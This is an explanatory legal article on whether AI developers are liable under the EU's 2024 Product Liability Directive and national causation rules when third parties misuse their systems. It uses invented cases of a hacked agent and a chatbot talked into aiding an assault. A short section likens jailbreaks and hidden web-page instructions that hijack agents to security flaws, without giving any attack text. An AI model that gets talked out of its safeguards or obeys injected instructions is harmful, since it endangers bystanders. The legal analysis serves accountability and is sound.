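# Liability for third-party misuse of AI under EU product liability law and civil-law rules on causation

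## When an AI developer can be sued in Europe for harm that someone else did

Civil-law rules on liability for third-party misuse of AI determine whether the company behind an AI system must compensate a person whom someone else has used the system to harm. The wrongdoer also owes compensation but may be untraceable or unable to pay, while the developer can usually be found and has money. European lawyers are divided between two main views: that the developer of a defective system must pay in full, whatever the wrongdoer contributed, or that a deliberate attack is the attacker's own doing and falls outside the developer's liability. On 9 December 2026, a new EU regime for defective products will replace the disputed rules, which date from 1985, and will expressly cover software, including AI.

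Three invented cases illustrate the dispute. In Case A, an attacker exploits a security flaw in an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and injures a bystander. In Case B, a user talks a chatbot into helping him attack a stranger, who is badly hurt. The chatbot had the safeguards that the public could expect. Case C is the same as Case B, except that the developer had left out a safeguard that the law required. None of the victims bought or used the system, but that alone does not bar their claims, because the new rules protect any natural person harmed by a defective product.

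### Two routes to compensation

A victim can sue the developer under strict liability, which applies even if the developer was not careless. The basis is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) (the "2024 Directive"), which replaces Directive 85/374/EEC (the "1985 Directive"). Member states must turn the 2024 Directive into national law, and the victim sues under the national statute. Except on a few listed matters, national law may not give victims more or less protection than the directive prescribes.

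The alternative is fault liability, under which a person who harms another through carelessness, intent or breach of a duty must compensate for the loss. The 2024 Directive allows victims to bring such claims alongside product liability claims. But fault liability is national law, and *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the independent European Law Institute, points out that the EU has no common scheme for personal injury caused by negligence. The European Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made fault claims over AI easier to prove.

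Under the strict route, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A defect is, roughly, a lack of the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The defect itself, not just the product, must have caused the damage. In Case A, the victim would have to show that the attacker got in through the security flaw. If he had used the owner's stolen password instead, the flaw would not have caused the damage. National law adds a test of legal causation, such as the adequacy theory, which is harder to meet when the attack was deliberate. Once defect and causation are established, however, the developer cannot reduce its liability on the ground that the attacker contributed to the damage.

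An outsider can hardly prove what went wrong inside an AI system, so the 2024 Directive gives claimants some help with proof. A claimant who makes the claim plausible can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. The victim in Case C would most obviously rely on this presumption, provided the missing safeguard counts as such a requirement. The court presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if such a defect typically leads to that kind of damage.

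Another rule covers cases of great technical complexity, such as those involving machine learning, an example given in the Directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble). If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer may rebut all of these presumptions, so they ease the burden of proof without reversing it.

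Many large AI developers are based outside the EU. They remain liable, and the victim may also sue whoever imported the system into the EU or acts as the developer's authorised representative there.

### Which AI systems count as products

Strict liability applies only to products. Under Recital 13 of the 2024 Directive, an AI system is a product whether it is supplied on a phone, in the cloud or by subscription, and its provider is a manufacturer. A company that supplies a chatbot in the course of business is supplying it commercially, even if it gives the chatbot away.

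The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model in a public repository is therefore not strictly liable under it, while a company that builds the same model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. Open-source software counts as commercial if users give money for it, or personal data that the supplier uses for more than security and compatibility. A company that publishes a model for free and earns its money elsewhere is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the release is part of its business, and the Directive contains no test for that.

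Mere information is not a product. Under the old rules, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused in *Krone* (2021) to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. A developer in Case B might argue that its chatbot also only provided information. The European Law Institute would probably disagree, judging by its example of a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin complaint. If a platform merely displays a post in which a typing error has turned eight minutes into eight hours, it has passed on information. But if an AI system composes the recipe from several sources and arrives at eight hours, its own functioning has caused the injury, and product liability can apply. The Institute takes the same view if a badly trained algorithm picks the one faulty recipe out of many correct ones. By that reasoning, advice that a chatbot composed for an attacker is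 the output of a product, but a stored document that it reproduced word for word might not be.

The boundary with services causes more trouble, because the 2024 Directive includes software supplied "as a service" and excludes services as such. The European Law Institute suggests asking who primarily uses the software. Someone who drives his own car uses a product; a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. Four criteria carry this over to software:

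- who decides to use this particular software for the purpose, rather than some alternative;
- who determines when, how often and in what circumstances it runs;
- who enters the prompts, commands or other input;
- who primarily oversees and assesses the output.

In Cases B and C, all four point to the user, so the chatbot is a product. The Institute reaches the same result for a companion chatbot that drives a lonely user to attempt suicide. In Case A, the agent is a product if its owner ran it for himself. If a firm ran it to serve customers, the firm provided a service, but the agent is still a product when the victim sues its developer. The Institute treats a self-driving taxi the same way in an example where the injured include a bystander.

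The developer's liability is less clear if it ran the agent itself as part of a service. The Institute cites *Veedfald* (2001), in which the Court of Justice held that product liability could apply to a fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own use and never sold. By analogy, a company that builds software and uses it to serve others could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The Institute is not sure that the analogy holds where software and service are closely interwoven. The service might also be treated as a component of the app through which customers reach it, if the app could not perform one of its functions without the service, but the Institute itself wonders whether that is too far-fetched.

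None of this binds a court. The Institute calls its test tentative, and national judges may draw the line elsewhere until the Court of Justice rules. The test gives a clear answer for an ordinary consumer chatbot. The main uncertainty is about systems that a developer operates behind its own service.

### Which harm counts

Article 6 of the 2024 Directive limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. The victim can recover medical costs, lost income and other material losses, with no statutory ceiling, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law provides for it. A company cannot claim for its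 own losses, though an insurer that has compensated the victim may take over the victim's claim.

The victims in Cases A, B and C easily meet this requirement because they suffered bodily injury, but victims of much more common kinds of misuse do not. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to transfer his savings. The father has lost money, but nothing he owns is damaged or destroyed. This is pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability under the Directive. A violation of privacy does not trigger it either. If an attacker copies and publishes a family's photographs, the family has not suffered damage that counts under the Directive, though it would have if the attacker had wiped the photographs and the family could not restore them at no cost.

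Most deepfake harm is not covered for similar reasons. A fake sexual image injures its victim's privacy, dignity and reputation, and Article 6 lists none of these. The exception is damage to the victim's psychological health, which must be medically certified, affect their general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy. Humiliation and distress below that threshold are not covered.

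The European Law Institute connects the short list of compensable harms with the purpose of the regime, which is to protect people, their property and their data against unsafe products. If a product could be defective merely because it was not useful, liability would extend to financial losses of every kind. The Institute accepts that, as a result, harm caused by AI through manipulation or discrimination will often go uncompensated under the Directive. Victims then have to rely on data protection law or on fault liability, where national law decides which losses can be compensated.

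### New systems, older models and late states

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", in May. Under that wording, neither directive would have covered a system released on 9 December, because the 1985 Directive continues to govern only products from before that date.

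Which liability rules apply depends on when the product first became available on the EU market, not on when the injury happened. If someone misuses a chatbot in 2028 that was released in the EU in 2025, the rules that predate the 2024 Directive apply. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* that it was disputed whether software counted as a product under those rules. A victim may therefore have to establish that the chatbot is a product before the court considers whether it was defective. For hosted models, the date could also be disputed, because the 2024 Directive has no rule on whether a customer who signs up in 2027 to a model that has been online since 2025 receives an old product or a new one.

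Most AI models change after release, though, and a substantial modification can bring an older one under the new rules. Product safety law decides which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, Article 4(18) of the 2024 Directive requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that it create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. An update that lets a 2025 chatbot operate its user's computer could well meet both conditions, while a routine security patch would not. According to the recitals, a substantially modified product that is supplied again is a new product, and the relevant date is when the change actually takes place. The recitals also say that software updates and an AI system's continuous learning can both be substantial modifications.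 The article on older products does not mention modifications, so the argument that the new rules apply to a modified older model rests on those recitals and on a provision that restarts the ten-year limit for claims after a substantial modification. The argument is good, but no court has tested it.

If another company substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control, for instance by removing its safeguards, and then puts it on the market, that company is liable as a manufacturer. It has the defences open to any manufacturer, and it also escapes liability if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

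All 27 member states have to transpose the Directive by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the international law firm Reed Smith, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by late summer. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use milder wording for the "excessive difficulties" that entitle a claimant to easier proof. This could help people harmed by AI systems in particular, but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits it.

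Germany has since joined the states that are ready. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. The law applies to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is behind, as parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. The justice ministry had sent parliament a draft on 23 October, and the consultation had ended on 12 November.

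The 2024 Directive makes no provision for victims in a state that has missed the transposition deadline, so they depend on general EU law. They cannot sue the developer directly under the Directive, because the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an untransposed directive gives no direct claim against a private party. They can demand that national judges interpret the existing statute in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, a duty that goes back to *Marleasing* (1990) among other judgments. In Austria that may not help them much, because the Product Liability Act of 1988 defines a product as a movable *tangible* thing. They can also still sue the developer under fault liability. If these routes fail, a victim can seek compensation from the state under *Francovich* (1991), and *Dillenkofer* (1996) established that taking no steps to transpose a directive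 by the deadline is a sufficiently serious breach. The victim must still show that the delay caused the loss, which means proving that a claim against the developer would have succeeded had the new law been in force.

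## Full liability despite the wrongdoer, and the dispute over whether a misused AI system is defective

In a state that has transposed the EU's 2024 Directive, the developer of a defective product is liable to the victim for the full damage even if an attacker helped cause it. Under Article 13(1), liability "is not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together cause the damage. A court therefore cannot reduce the award to match the developer's share of the blame, or reject the claim merely because the attacker behaved far worse. The article makes no exception for deliberate acts, but it applies only if the defect was one of the causes. It leaves intact national rules on recourse, meaning claims between those who owe the same debt.

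Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which people seldom do by accident. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but they guide interpretation, and this one makes it hard to argue that the drafters were thinking only of careless third parties.

Most of this rule predates the 2024 directive. Under Article 8(1) of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), a third party's contribution did not "reduce" the producer's liability either. But Article 8(1) lacked the words "or disallowed", which appeared in Article 8(2), on the victim's own fault. A defendant could therefore argue that a sufficiently serious act by a third party might still remove liability altogether. The argument was never strong, because according to the preamble the contributions of others did not affect the producer's liability. The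 2024 directive adds the missing words and the example of the attacker.

National courts had reached similar results earlier. Texas Law's *Tort Law*, a table of German decisions, includes a 1972 case in which a doctor injected an anaesthetic into an artery instead of a vein and the patient needed an amputation. The manufacturer had warned against this, but not clearly enough, and the doctor's negligence did not affect the manufacturer's liability. However, the doctor had not acted maliciously.

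Article 11(1)(c) of the 2024 Directive lets a developer escape liability by showing that the flaw appeared only after release. Article 11(2) withdraws that defence where the defect lies in software, or in a lack of updates needed for safety, that is within the manufacturer's control. A developer has control as long as it can supply updates, which for a chatbot that runs on its own servers means as long as the chatbot exists. A developer that has published a model for download cannot repair the copies on other people's machines, and recital 51 exempts manufacturers where supplying or installing an update is beyond their control. The developer is liable for the damage if a missing update leaves the product defective, although the Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates.

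### What the developer owes and what it can recover

Suppose the damage in Case A is €400,000 and an untraceable attacker bears 95% of the blame. The developer still owes the victim the full €400,000, although its own 5% share would be only €20,000. Only the victim's fault can lower the sum. If the victim owned the agent and negligently skipped an update that would have closed the flaw, the court may reduce the award under Article 13(2). The Directive sets no formula for the reduction, but if the court deducted 25%, the developer would owe €300,000.

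The owner is a third party in relation to an injured bystander, so the owner's negligence does not reduce the bystander's compensation unless the bystander is legally responsible for the owner. The skipped update can still help the developer, but only if the flaw arose after release. The developer can then plead that the product lacked the update for reasons beyond its control, and recital 51 gives the example of an owner who fails to install an update.

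A developer that has paid compensation may try to recover money from the attacker. Article 14 of the Directive covers only recourse between businesses that are liable under it, so a claim against the attacker depends on national law. German law, for example, treats several wrongdoers as joint debtors and lets the one who has paid claim the others' shares. If the shares matched each party's blame, the developer could recover €380,000. But it would first have to find the attacker, and many attackers are anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. In practice, Article 13(1) makes the developer bear the risk that the attacker cannot pay.

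Recourse against another business is worth more than recourse against the wrongdoer. If a firm built the agent on another company's defective model, the victim can claim the full sum from either, and the firm can then seek reimbursement from the model's developer. It cannot do so if the developer was a small enterprise when it released the model and the firm waived recourse by contract. No contract can limit what either company owes the victim, so neither can defeat the victim's claim with a clause in the terms of use that makes users responsible for all misuse.

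### Whether a tool is defective because criminals can use it

The opposing argument is that Article 13(1) protects claims over defective products but does not make any product defective. Even recital 55 refers to a vulnerability that leaves the product "less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect", which implies that some vulnerabilities do not. People do not consider kitchen knives defective just because some are used to commit murder. The European Law Institute similarly argues that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, that the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety, and that damage caused by a product does not prove a defect.

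Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product. According to recital 31, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A man who coaxes a chatbot into helping him attack a stranger resembles neither. His conduct may be foreseeable in the sense that a developer with millions of users can be sure some will try it, but it is hardly reasonable. The preamble to the 1985 directive already excluded unreasonable misuse in similar terms.

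Developers may also cite recital 46, under which foreseeable use covers uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". If that definition applied to the whole Directive, the victim in Case B could not rely on foreseeable use at all. But the recital applies it to only one of the several presumptions of a defect it covers, the presumption for obvious malfunctions, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. There is good reason to keep that presumption narrow, because a claimant who benefits from it need not prove a defect by other means. A developer could reply that the phrase should have the same meaning in the assessment of defects, but recital 31 explains foreseeable use separately for that assessment, and its explanation does not include lawfulness.

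A stronger objection to excluding crime altogether is that Article 7 requires courts to consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", which exist because people break the law. If courts had to ignore criminal behaviour, the example of an attacker in recital 55 would be pointless. The opposing view therefore has to be narrower. Its proponents can accept that a product must resist outsiders who break into it, but still deny that it must resist its own user.

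The product's purpose does not settle the matter either. Riehm (2019), in *Produkthaftungsrecht*, his lecture notes on German product liability law, distinguishes foreseeable improper use, such as a child swallowing a toy, from misuse wholly contrary to the product's purpose, which the manufacturer need not take into account. The distinction works for toys, but a general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, some of which nobody anticipated. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, observes that this versatility upsets a regulatory scheme built on intended uses. The defect test has the same difficulty, because almost no request is contrary to the purpose of a system that answers nearly anything. A developer can narrow the purpose by training the chatbot to refuse violent requests and advertising that it does, but this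 gives the public more reason to expect the refusals to work.

### What German and Austrian courts have made of misuse

The older case law mostly concerns careless users. In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), a ruling on a water heater, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the BGH) held that the public may generally expect a product to pose no serious danger in foreseeable, usual use that follows the instructions. According to the rest of the official summary, reproduced in Burckhardt's *Berechtigte Sicherheitserwartung an ein Produkt* (2013), the manufacturer need not guard against every kind of careless handling, which can include faulty installation. This helps developers, although the court expressly extended the protection to uninvolved third parties, such as the victims in Cases A, B and C.

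Courts have required more of manufacturers where misuse is predictable. In a 1998 decision published by the legal publisher Haufe, the BGH required special warnings on fireworks because young children might use them unsupervised. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2001), considered an airtight undersuit that had blocked the outlet valve of an amateur diver's drysuit. It held that a manufacturer is liable for a product that is sound in general but dangerous in a particular use if the manufacturer had to expect that use and gave no warning. An earlier line of Austrian cases, beginning with OGH (1992), extends the manufacturer's duty in some circumstances to use contrary to the product's purpose.

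A BGH judgment of 7 July 1981 concerns a case closer to deliberate abuse. The German government summarised it in a reply to parliament on solvent sniffing, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Lösemittelsucht unter Jugendlichen („Schnüffler")* (1983). A 15-year-old boy had died after inhaling a refrigerant sold for commercial use. The court dismissed his parents' claim against the manufacturer, holding that manufacturers must in principle warn only of dangers that arise in the intended use. It allowed an exception where the danger of a specific misuse has already become apparent, for instance if it had been known before the boy's death that the refrigerant was especially suitable for sniffing.

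The judgment is only a rough guide to AI misuse. It predates both directives and concerned a duty to warn, and the boy harmed himself, while the victims in Cases B and C had no part in the misuse. A warning would not have helped them, since an attacker ignores it. But the exception is relevant, because ways of talking chatbots out of their safeguards have been public knowledge for years, and a developer can hardly claim that this danger is not yet apparent. The government also concluded, as a matter of policy and not of law, that a manufacturer should remove or change the dangerous ingredient where a specific misuse becomes clear. The maker of one glue thinner had done so in 1977, after researchers found that one ingredient made another more toxic to the nerves. For a chatbot, the equivalent change would be a better safeguard.

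### Safety that the law requires

Under the 1985 Directive, a product was defective only if it lacked the safety that people may expect. Under Article 7(1) of the 2024 Directive, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety "required under Union or national law". This is the best reply to the argument that a misused chatbot is no more defective than a kitchen knife used in a stabbing. If a law requires chatbots to have a certain safeguard against violent misuse, a chatbot without it is defective whether or not such misuse is reasonable, because the legislature has decided that the product must withstand it.

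Article 10(2)(b) adds the presumption of defectiveness already mentioned for Case C, which applies when a product breaches mandatory rules meant to prevent such damage. It may be most useful for rules that serve safety indirectly, since a product without the required safety is already defective by definition. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function. The missing log does not itself injure anyone, but it makes a defect harder to prove, so the court presumes a defect unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

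According to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court may consider a notice that the chatbot may produce dangerous answers, because the notice is part of how the product is presented, but it does not replace a missing safeguard.

It is less clear which rules count. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is the obvious candidate. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against attack and test them, including by trying to trigger unwanted behaviour. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August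 2027 to comply. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The duties are mandatory, but many fit the presumption badly because they regulate the company's conduct rather than the product's characteristics. A provider that fails to report an incident may still have a safe model. The mismatch is greater in the Code of Practice, which providers may use to show compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 covers assigning responsibility for risks within the company, funding the people who hold it and promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code is voluntary, and a breach of that commitment would be weak evidence that a particular chatbot was unsafe.

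The duty to mitigate systemic risks is a better candidate, but the developer would object that it is meant to prevent large-scale harm, not an assault on one person. That objection is weak if the model helped someone make a chemical weapon and strong if it helped plan a stabbing. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging and resistance to manipulated inputs, are much closer to classic product safety rules. But they do not cover ordinary chatbots, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

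For security flaws, the most obvious source of requirements is the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements. The European Law Institute links the Act to the Directive's rule on missing updates because the Act obliges manufacturers to provide security updates. Its requirements for the products themselves fit the presumption of defectiveness well, but they do not apply until 11 December 2027. Only the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since September 2026. The Act may also not cover a chatbot that people use only through a browser.

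For the first year of the new liability regime, victims will therefore have to rely on other safety rules. The General Product Safety Regulation, which recital 46 cites as an example of mandatory safety rules, has applied since December 2024. One factor in its assessment of consumer products is whether they have the cybersecurity features needed to protect them against malicious third parties. That factor would suit Case A if the agent is a consumer product. But the Regulation defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software, so whether it applies to a standalone AI system is debatable.

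### Bypassed safeguards and unknown attacks

If no specific rule applies, the court has to decide what the public may expect, which depends largely on whether a bypassed safeguard resembles a security vulnerability. The two are technically similar because in both cases someone finds an input that makes the software do what its developer tried to prevent, and the developer can respond with an update. An instruction hidden on a web page that hijacks an AI agent may work much like a prompt that a user writes to get around a chatbot's refusals. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems treat manipulated inputs as a cybersecurity problem.

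A hacker turns the product against its owner, who may expect protection from that, whereas the user in Case B turns it against someone else. But the Directive protects any injured person, and it judges defects by the expectations of the public at large, which includes people who never use the product. It makes no difference to the person in hospital whether the attacker broke into the system or had an account. The analogy with hacking is therefore sound in that a court should not dismiss a weak safeguard just because a user exploited it. But not every successful bypass or hack proves a defect.

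A victim might also rely on Article 7(2)(i), which covers products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms. A chatbot is not such a product, but a separate filter that screens its answers might be, and the filter's failure could make the whole chatbot defective. The argument is weaker if the chatbot's refusals come only from the model's training, because then there is no separate component to examine.

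National courts will largely decide how good a safeguard must be. The European Law Institute notes that lawyers dispute whether a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or the benefits of greater safety against its cost. This could decide cases about chatbots, because a system that refused every question about poisons would be safer but useless to a parent whose child has swallowed something. The Institute thinks a victim need not find an error in the code or show what the correct code would have been, since a court can look at how the software behaves. Under Article 7(3), a later update is not enough by itself to make the earlier version defective, so a developer can improve a safeguard after an attack without conceding a defect.

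Developers also have a defence under Article 11(1)(e) if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew, so an attack method described in an obscure paper may count against it. Under the 1985 Directive, the relevant moment was when the product went into circulation. The new article mentions that moment "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. A developer might argue that it can choose the earlier date, but recital 52 refers only to the period of control. If the recital's wording is followed, the developer of a hosted chatbot has to keep up with research until the day of the injury.

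The defence also depends on how the defect is described. A sequence of words that defeats a safeguard may be new even though the general weakness it exploits has long been known. If the defect is the general weakness, the defence fails. Recital 32 supports this conclusion, since it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The defence is most plausible for an entirely new kind of attack, but even then member states may exclude it for certain types of product if the public interest justifies this.

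Another defence could apply if thieves steal a model that the developer has never released. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The victim of an attack carried out with the stolen model would then have no claim against the developer under the Directive, however poor the safeguards were.

### The defect test in Cases A, B and C

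In Case A, the agent is probably defective. The public may expect software that can injure people to be protected against intruders, and recital 32 confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can be a defect. A developer that knew of the flaw and did not fix it has little defence. If the flaw was previously unknown, the developer can argue that the public could not expect protection against it or, failing that, that the defect was undiscoverable.

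The chatbot in Case B had the safeguards that the public could expect. Unless it lacked something the law required, it is therefore not defective and Article 13(1) does not apply. In a real lawsuit, the parties would dispute whether the safeguards met that standard. The victim would have a stronger case if the user had relied on a trick that had circulated for months, or if the developer had advertised that its chatbot could not be used for violence. Evidence that a rival's chatbot would have refused would also help, but a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

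In Case C, the missing safeguard makes the chatbot defective if the law required it for product safety. The victim need not show that the public expected the safeguard, and the chatbot is still defective despite the attacker's bad intentions. Real examples are hard to find for now, because the AI Act does not prescribe particular safeguards against violent requests to an ordinary chatbot. If the developer has breached only a duty to assess risks or to organise itself properly, the victim may have to rely on public expectations, as in Case B.

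## Whether a deliberate act by someone else breaks the causal chain

A victim who has proved a defect must still prove that it caused the injury. Factual causation is the easier part. In Case A, the attacker would not have got in without the security flaw. But every injury has many factual causes. The attacker's electricity supplier is one, since his computer needed power, yet nobody would hold the supplier liable. Courts therefore apply a further test, legal causation, to decide which factual causes a person is liable for. The European Law Institute observes that national laws differ on this test. Some require an "adequate" consequence, and others a foreseeable or direct one.

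### Adequacy theory

In the 1880s, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed that people should be liable only for consequences that their kind of conduct generally tends to cause. Suppose a coachman falls asleep, the coach takes a wrong road, and lightning kills the passenger there. The coachman's sleep is a factual cause of the death, but he is not liable because falling asleep does not generally make a lightning strike more likely. He would be liable if the coach had overturned and killed the passenger instead.

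Germany's BGH set out its version of the theory in *BGHZ 3, 261* (1951), a case about a canal lock. Staff could let vessels through side by side only if their combined width was at most 11.75 metres. One skipper gave his barge's width as 5 metres when it was 5.87, so staff let it in beside a 6.67-metre motor ship. The combined width appeared to be 11.67 metres but was 12.54, and the lock chamber narrowed to 12.31 metres towards the bottom. The vessels jammed as the water fell, but there was no provable damage until the staff ignored their instructions and let water back in, and the motor ship sank.

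The false statement was a factual cause, because the staff would otherwise not have put the vessels side by side. To decide whether it was also an adequate cause, the BGH used a formula that the jurist Traeger had published in 1904. The judge first takes the facts that an "optimal" observer could have recognised when the statement was made, plus any others that the skipper knew. The judge then uses all human experience available at the time of judgment to assess whether, on those facts, the statement appreciably increased the objective possibility of this kind of consequence. The statement is not an adequate cause if it could lead to the damage only in quite improbable circumstances that people normally disregard.

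The optimal observer test is a compromise between two earlier views. Von Kries counted only what the person concerned knew or could have known, which was too narrow for strict liability. The jurist Rümelin counted every existing circumstance, including those discovered only afterwards, which excluded too little.

The lower court had held that the staff's blunders did not break the causal chain, mainly because the staff had not sunk the ship on purpose. The BGH replied that intention is irrelevant to this question, and sent the case back for a finding on whether an optimal observer would have foreseen what the staff did. This helps victims of AI misuse, because a malicious attack can still be entirely predictable. An observer who understands software would expect someone to exploit a serious flaw.

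Critics object that an observer who knows so much will hardly ever be surprised, so the theory excludes very little. The case law supports them. In *RGZ 105, 264* (1922), a policeman shot a man in the arm by mistake, and the man died after catching influenza in hospital. The Reichsgericht, the BGH's predecessor, held that the causal link was adequate. A 1955 judgment, published in translation by the University of Texas School of Law, reached the same conclusion about a typhus inoculation and a fatal sarcoma, although the court accepted that such a development was medically rare.

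The BGH did find adequacy lacking in 1952, when a man who had lost a leg in a traffic accident died eight years later under artillery fire because he could not reach shelter. The court reasoned that lameness does not appreciably increase the probability of being hit by a shell. That reasoning is difficult to accept when the man could not run for cover, and the result was probably based more on a sense of fairness than on probability. In its 1951 judgment, the court had already conceded that the real question was how far liability can equitably extend.

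### The protective purpose test

German courts therefore also apply the protective purpose test, which asks whether the breached rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Texas Law summarises a 1958 case in which a motorcyclist collided with a negligent driver. After being convicted of speeding and then acquitted at a rehearing, the motorcyclist tried to recover his defence costs from the driver's widow. A prosecution is not an improbable result of a collision, but the BGH rejected the claim because the traffic rule was not meant to protect road users against such costs.

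In Case C, the result of the test depends on why the law required the safeguard that the developer left out. If the purpose was to stop chatbots from helping with violence, the safeguard was meant to protect people like the injured stranger. If the purpose was only to keep pornography away from children, his injury falls outside it, even if the same filter would by chance have blocked the attacker's request.

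### Free decisions and deliberate crimes

The leading German case on an intervening free decision is *BGHZ 58, 162* (1972). A Dutch army lorry had collided with a car and blocked a road. Several drivers lost patience and drove around the wreck over the cycle path and footway, causing DM 1,736.58 in damage. The city could not trace them, so it sued the German state, which was responsible under a NATO agreement for any liability arising from the lorry.

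The BGH readily found adequate causation because impatient drivers often do this. It also held that the drivers' deliberate and unlawful conduct did not in itself rule out the defendant's liability. But it rejected the city's claim because the drivers had acted of their own free will, the accident had only given them a motive, and they alone were "masters" of what happened next. The lorry driver had neither the power nor the duty to stop them. Legal scholars had mostly condemned a Düsseldorf court's earlier decision on a damaged grass verge, and the BGH agreed with them.

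Developers can rely on this case, because the city's claim rested on strict liability for vehicles and the BGH held that the problem was the same as under fault liability. But the judgment also lists deliberate crimes for which the person who made them possible is liable. A driver whose collision scatters a van's cargo across the road must pay for what thieves take, because he created the danger of theft. Someone who has contracted to guard an object cannot tell its owner to claim from the thief instead. A car's keeper can even be liable when a joy-rider uses the car to kill someone intentionally. The English translation calls the killing "reckless", but the BGH's word, *vorsätzlich*, means "intentional".

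These examples differ from the footway case in what the defendant contributed. The lorry gave other drivers a reason to misbehave in their own cars, whereas the joy-rider kills someone with the keeper's car, and the thieves take goods that the collision left unprotected. A developer whose insecure agent is used by an attacker is much like the car's keeper. A chatbot that supplies a plan for an assault is a less obvious case, because the attacker still carries out the assault himself.

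The BGH treats a free decision as excluding liability only in exceptional cases, even where the decision was the victim's own. In a 1991 case listed in Texas Law's table, an accident victim had found better-paid work, left it for another job and ended up earning less than before the accident. He could not recover that loss. But in 1964 a Stuttgart court held that a man hurt while rescuing people from a burning car could claim against the drunk driver who had crashed it. The man had chosen to intervene, but his choice was justified and the crash had prompted it.

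### French, Dutch and common-law approaches

French law is more favourable to victims. A third party's act releases the defendant completely only if it amounts to *force majeure*, meaning that it was outside the defendant's control and he could neither foresee nor prevent it. Otherwise he owes the victim the full sum and can seek a contribution from the third party. For products, Article 1245-13 of the Civil Code follows the 1985 Directive, under which a third party's act does not reduce the producer's liability. The article lacks the words "or disallowed", which the 2024 Directive adds after "reduced", so a producer could still try to argue *force majeure*. That argument is much harder to make under the 2024 Directive.

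Under Article 6:98 of the Dutch Civil Code, the damage must be so connected with the event that a court can reasonably attribute it to the defendant, given the nature of the liability and of the damage. Article 6:163 adds a separate protective purpose test, which rules out compensation where the breached rule was not meant to protect against the damage the victim suffered (van der Kooij 2021, *Toerekening van schade na 'Groningen' en 'Alphen aan den Rijn'*, an article on two Supreme Court judgments).

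One of those judgments concerned a mass shooting in April 2011, when a man opened fire in a shopping centre in Alphen aan den Rijn. He killed six people and then himself, according to *Dutch national police service liable for unlawful granting of firearms permit*, an article by the law firm Stibbe. Victims and relatives sued the police, who had given him a permit for the guns he used despite his known psychiatric problems.

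The district court in The Hague dismissed the claim on protective purpose grounds, but the court of appeal reversed that decision in March 2018, according to *The appeal in the shooting incident in Alphen aan den Rijn*, by the law firm VBK. *Police can be held liable for Dutch shopping centre killing spree* (DutchNews.nl, 2018) reports that the appeal court reasoned that, to protect the public, the authorities refuse permits to people who might abuse them. The Supreme Court also held the police civilly liable in September 2019. The police later set up a foundation to pay compensation, which the justice minister announced in a letter to parliament, *Schietincident Alphen aan den Rijn* (2020).

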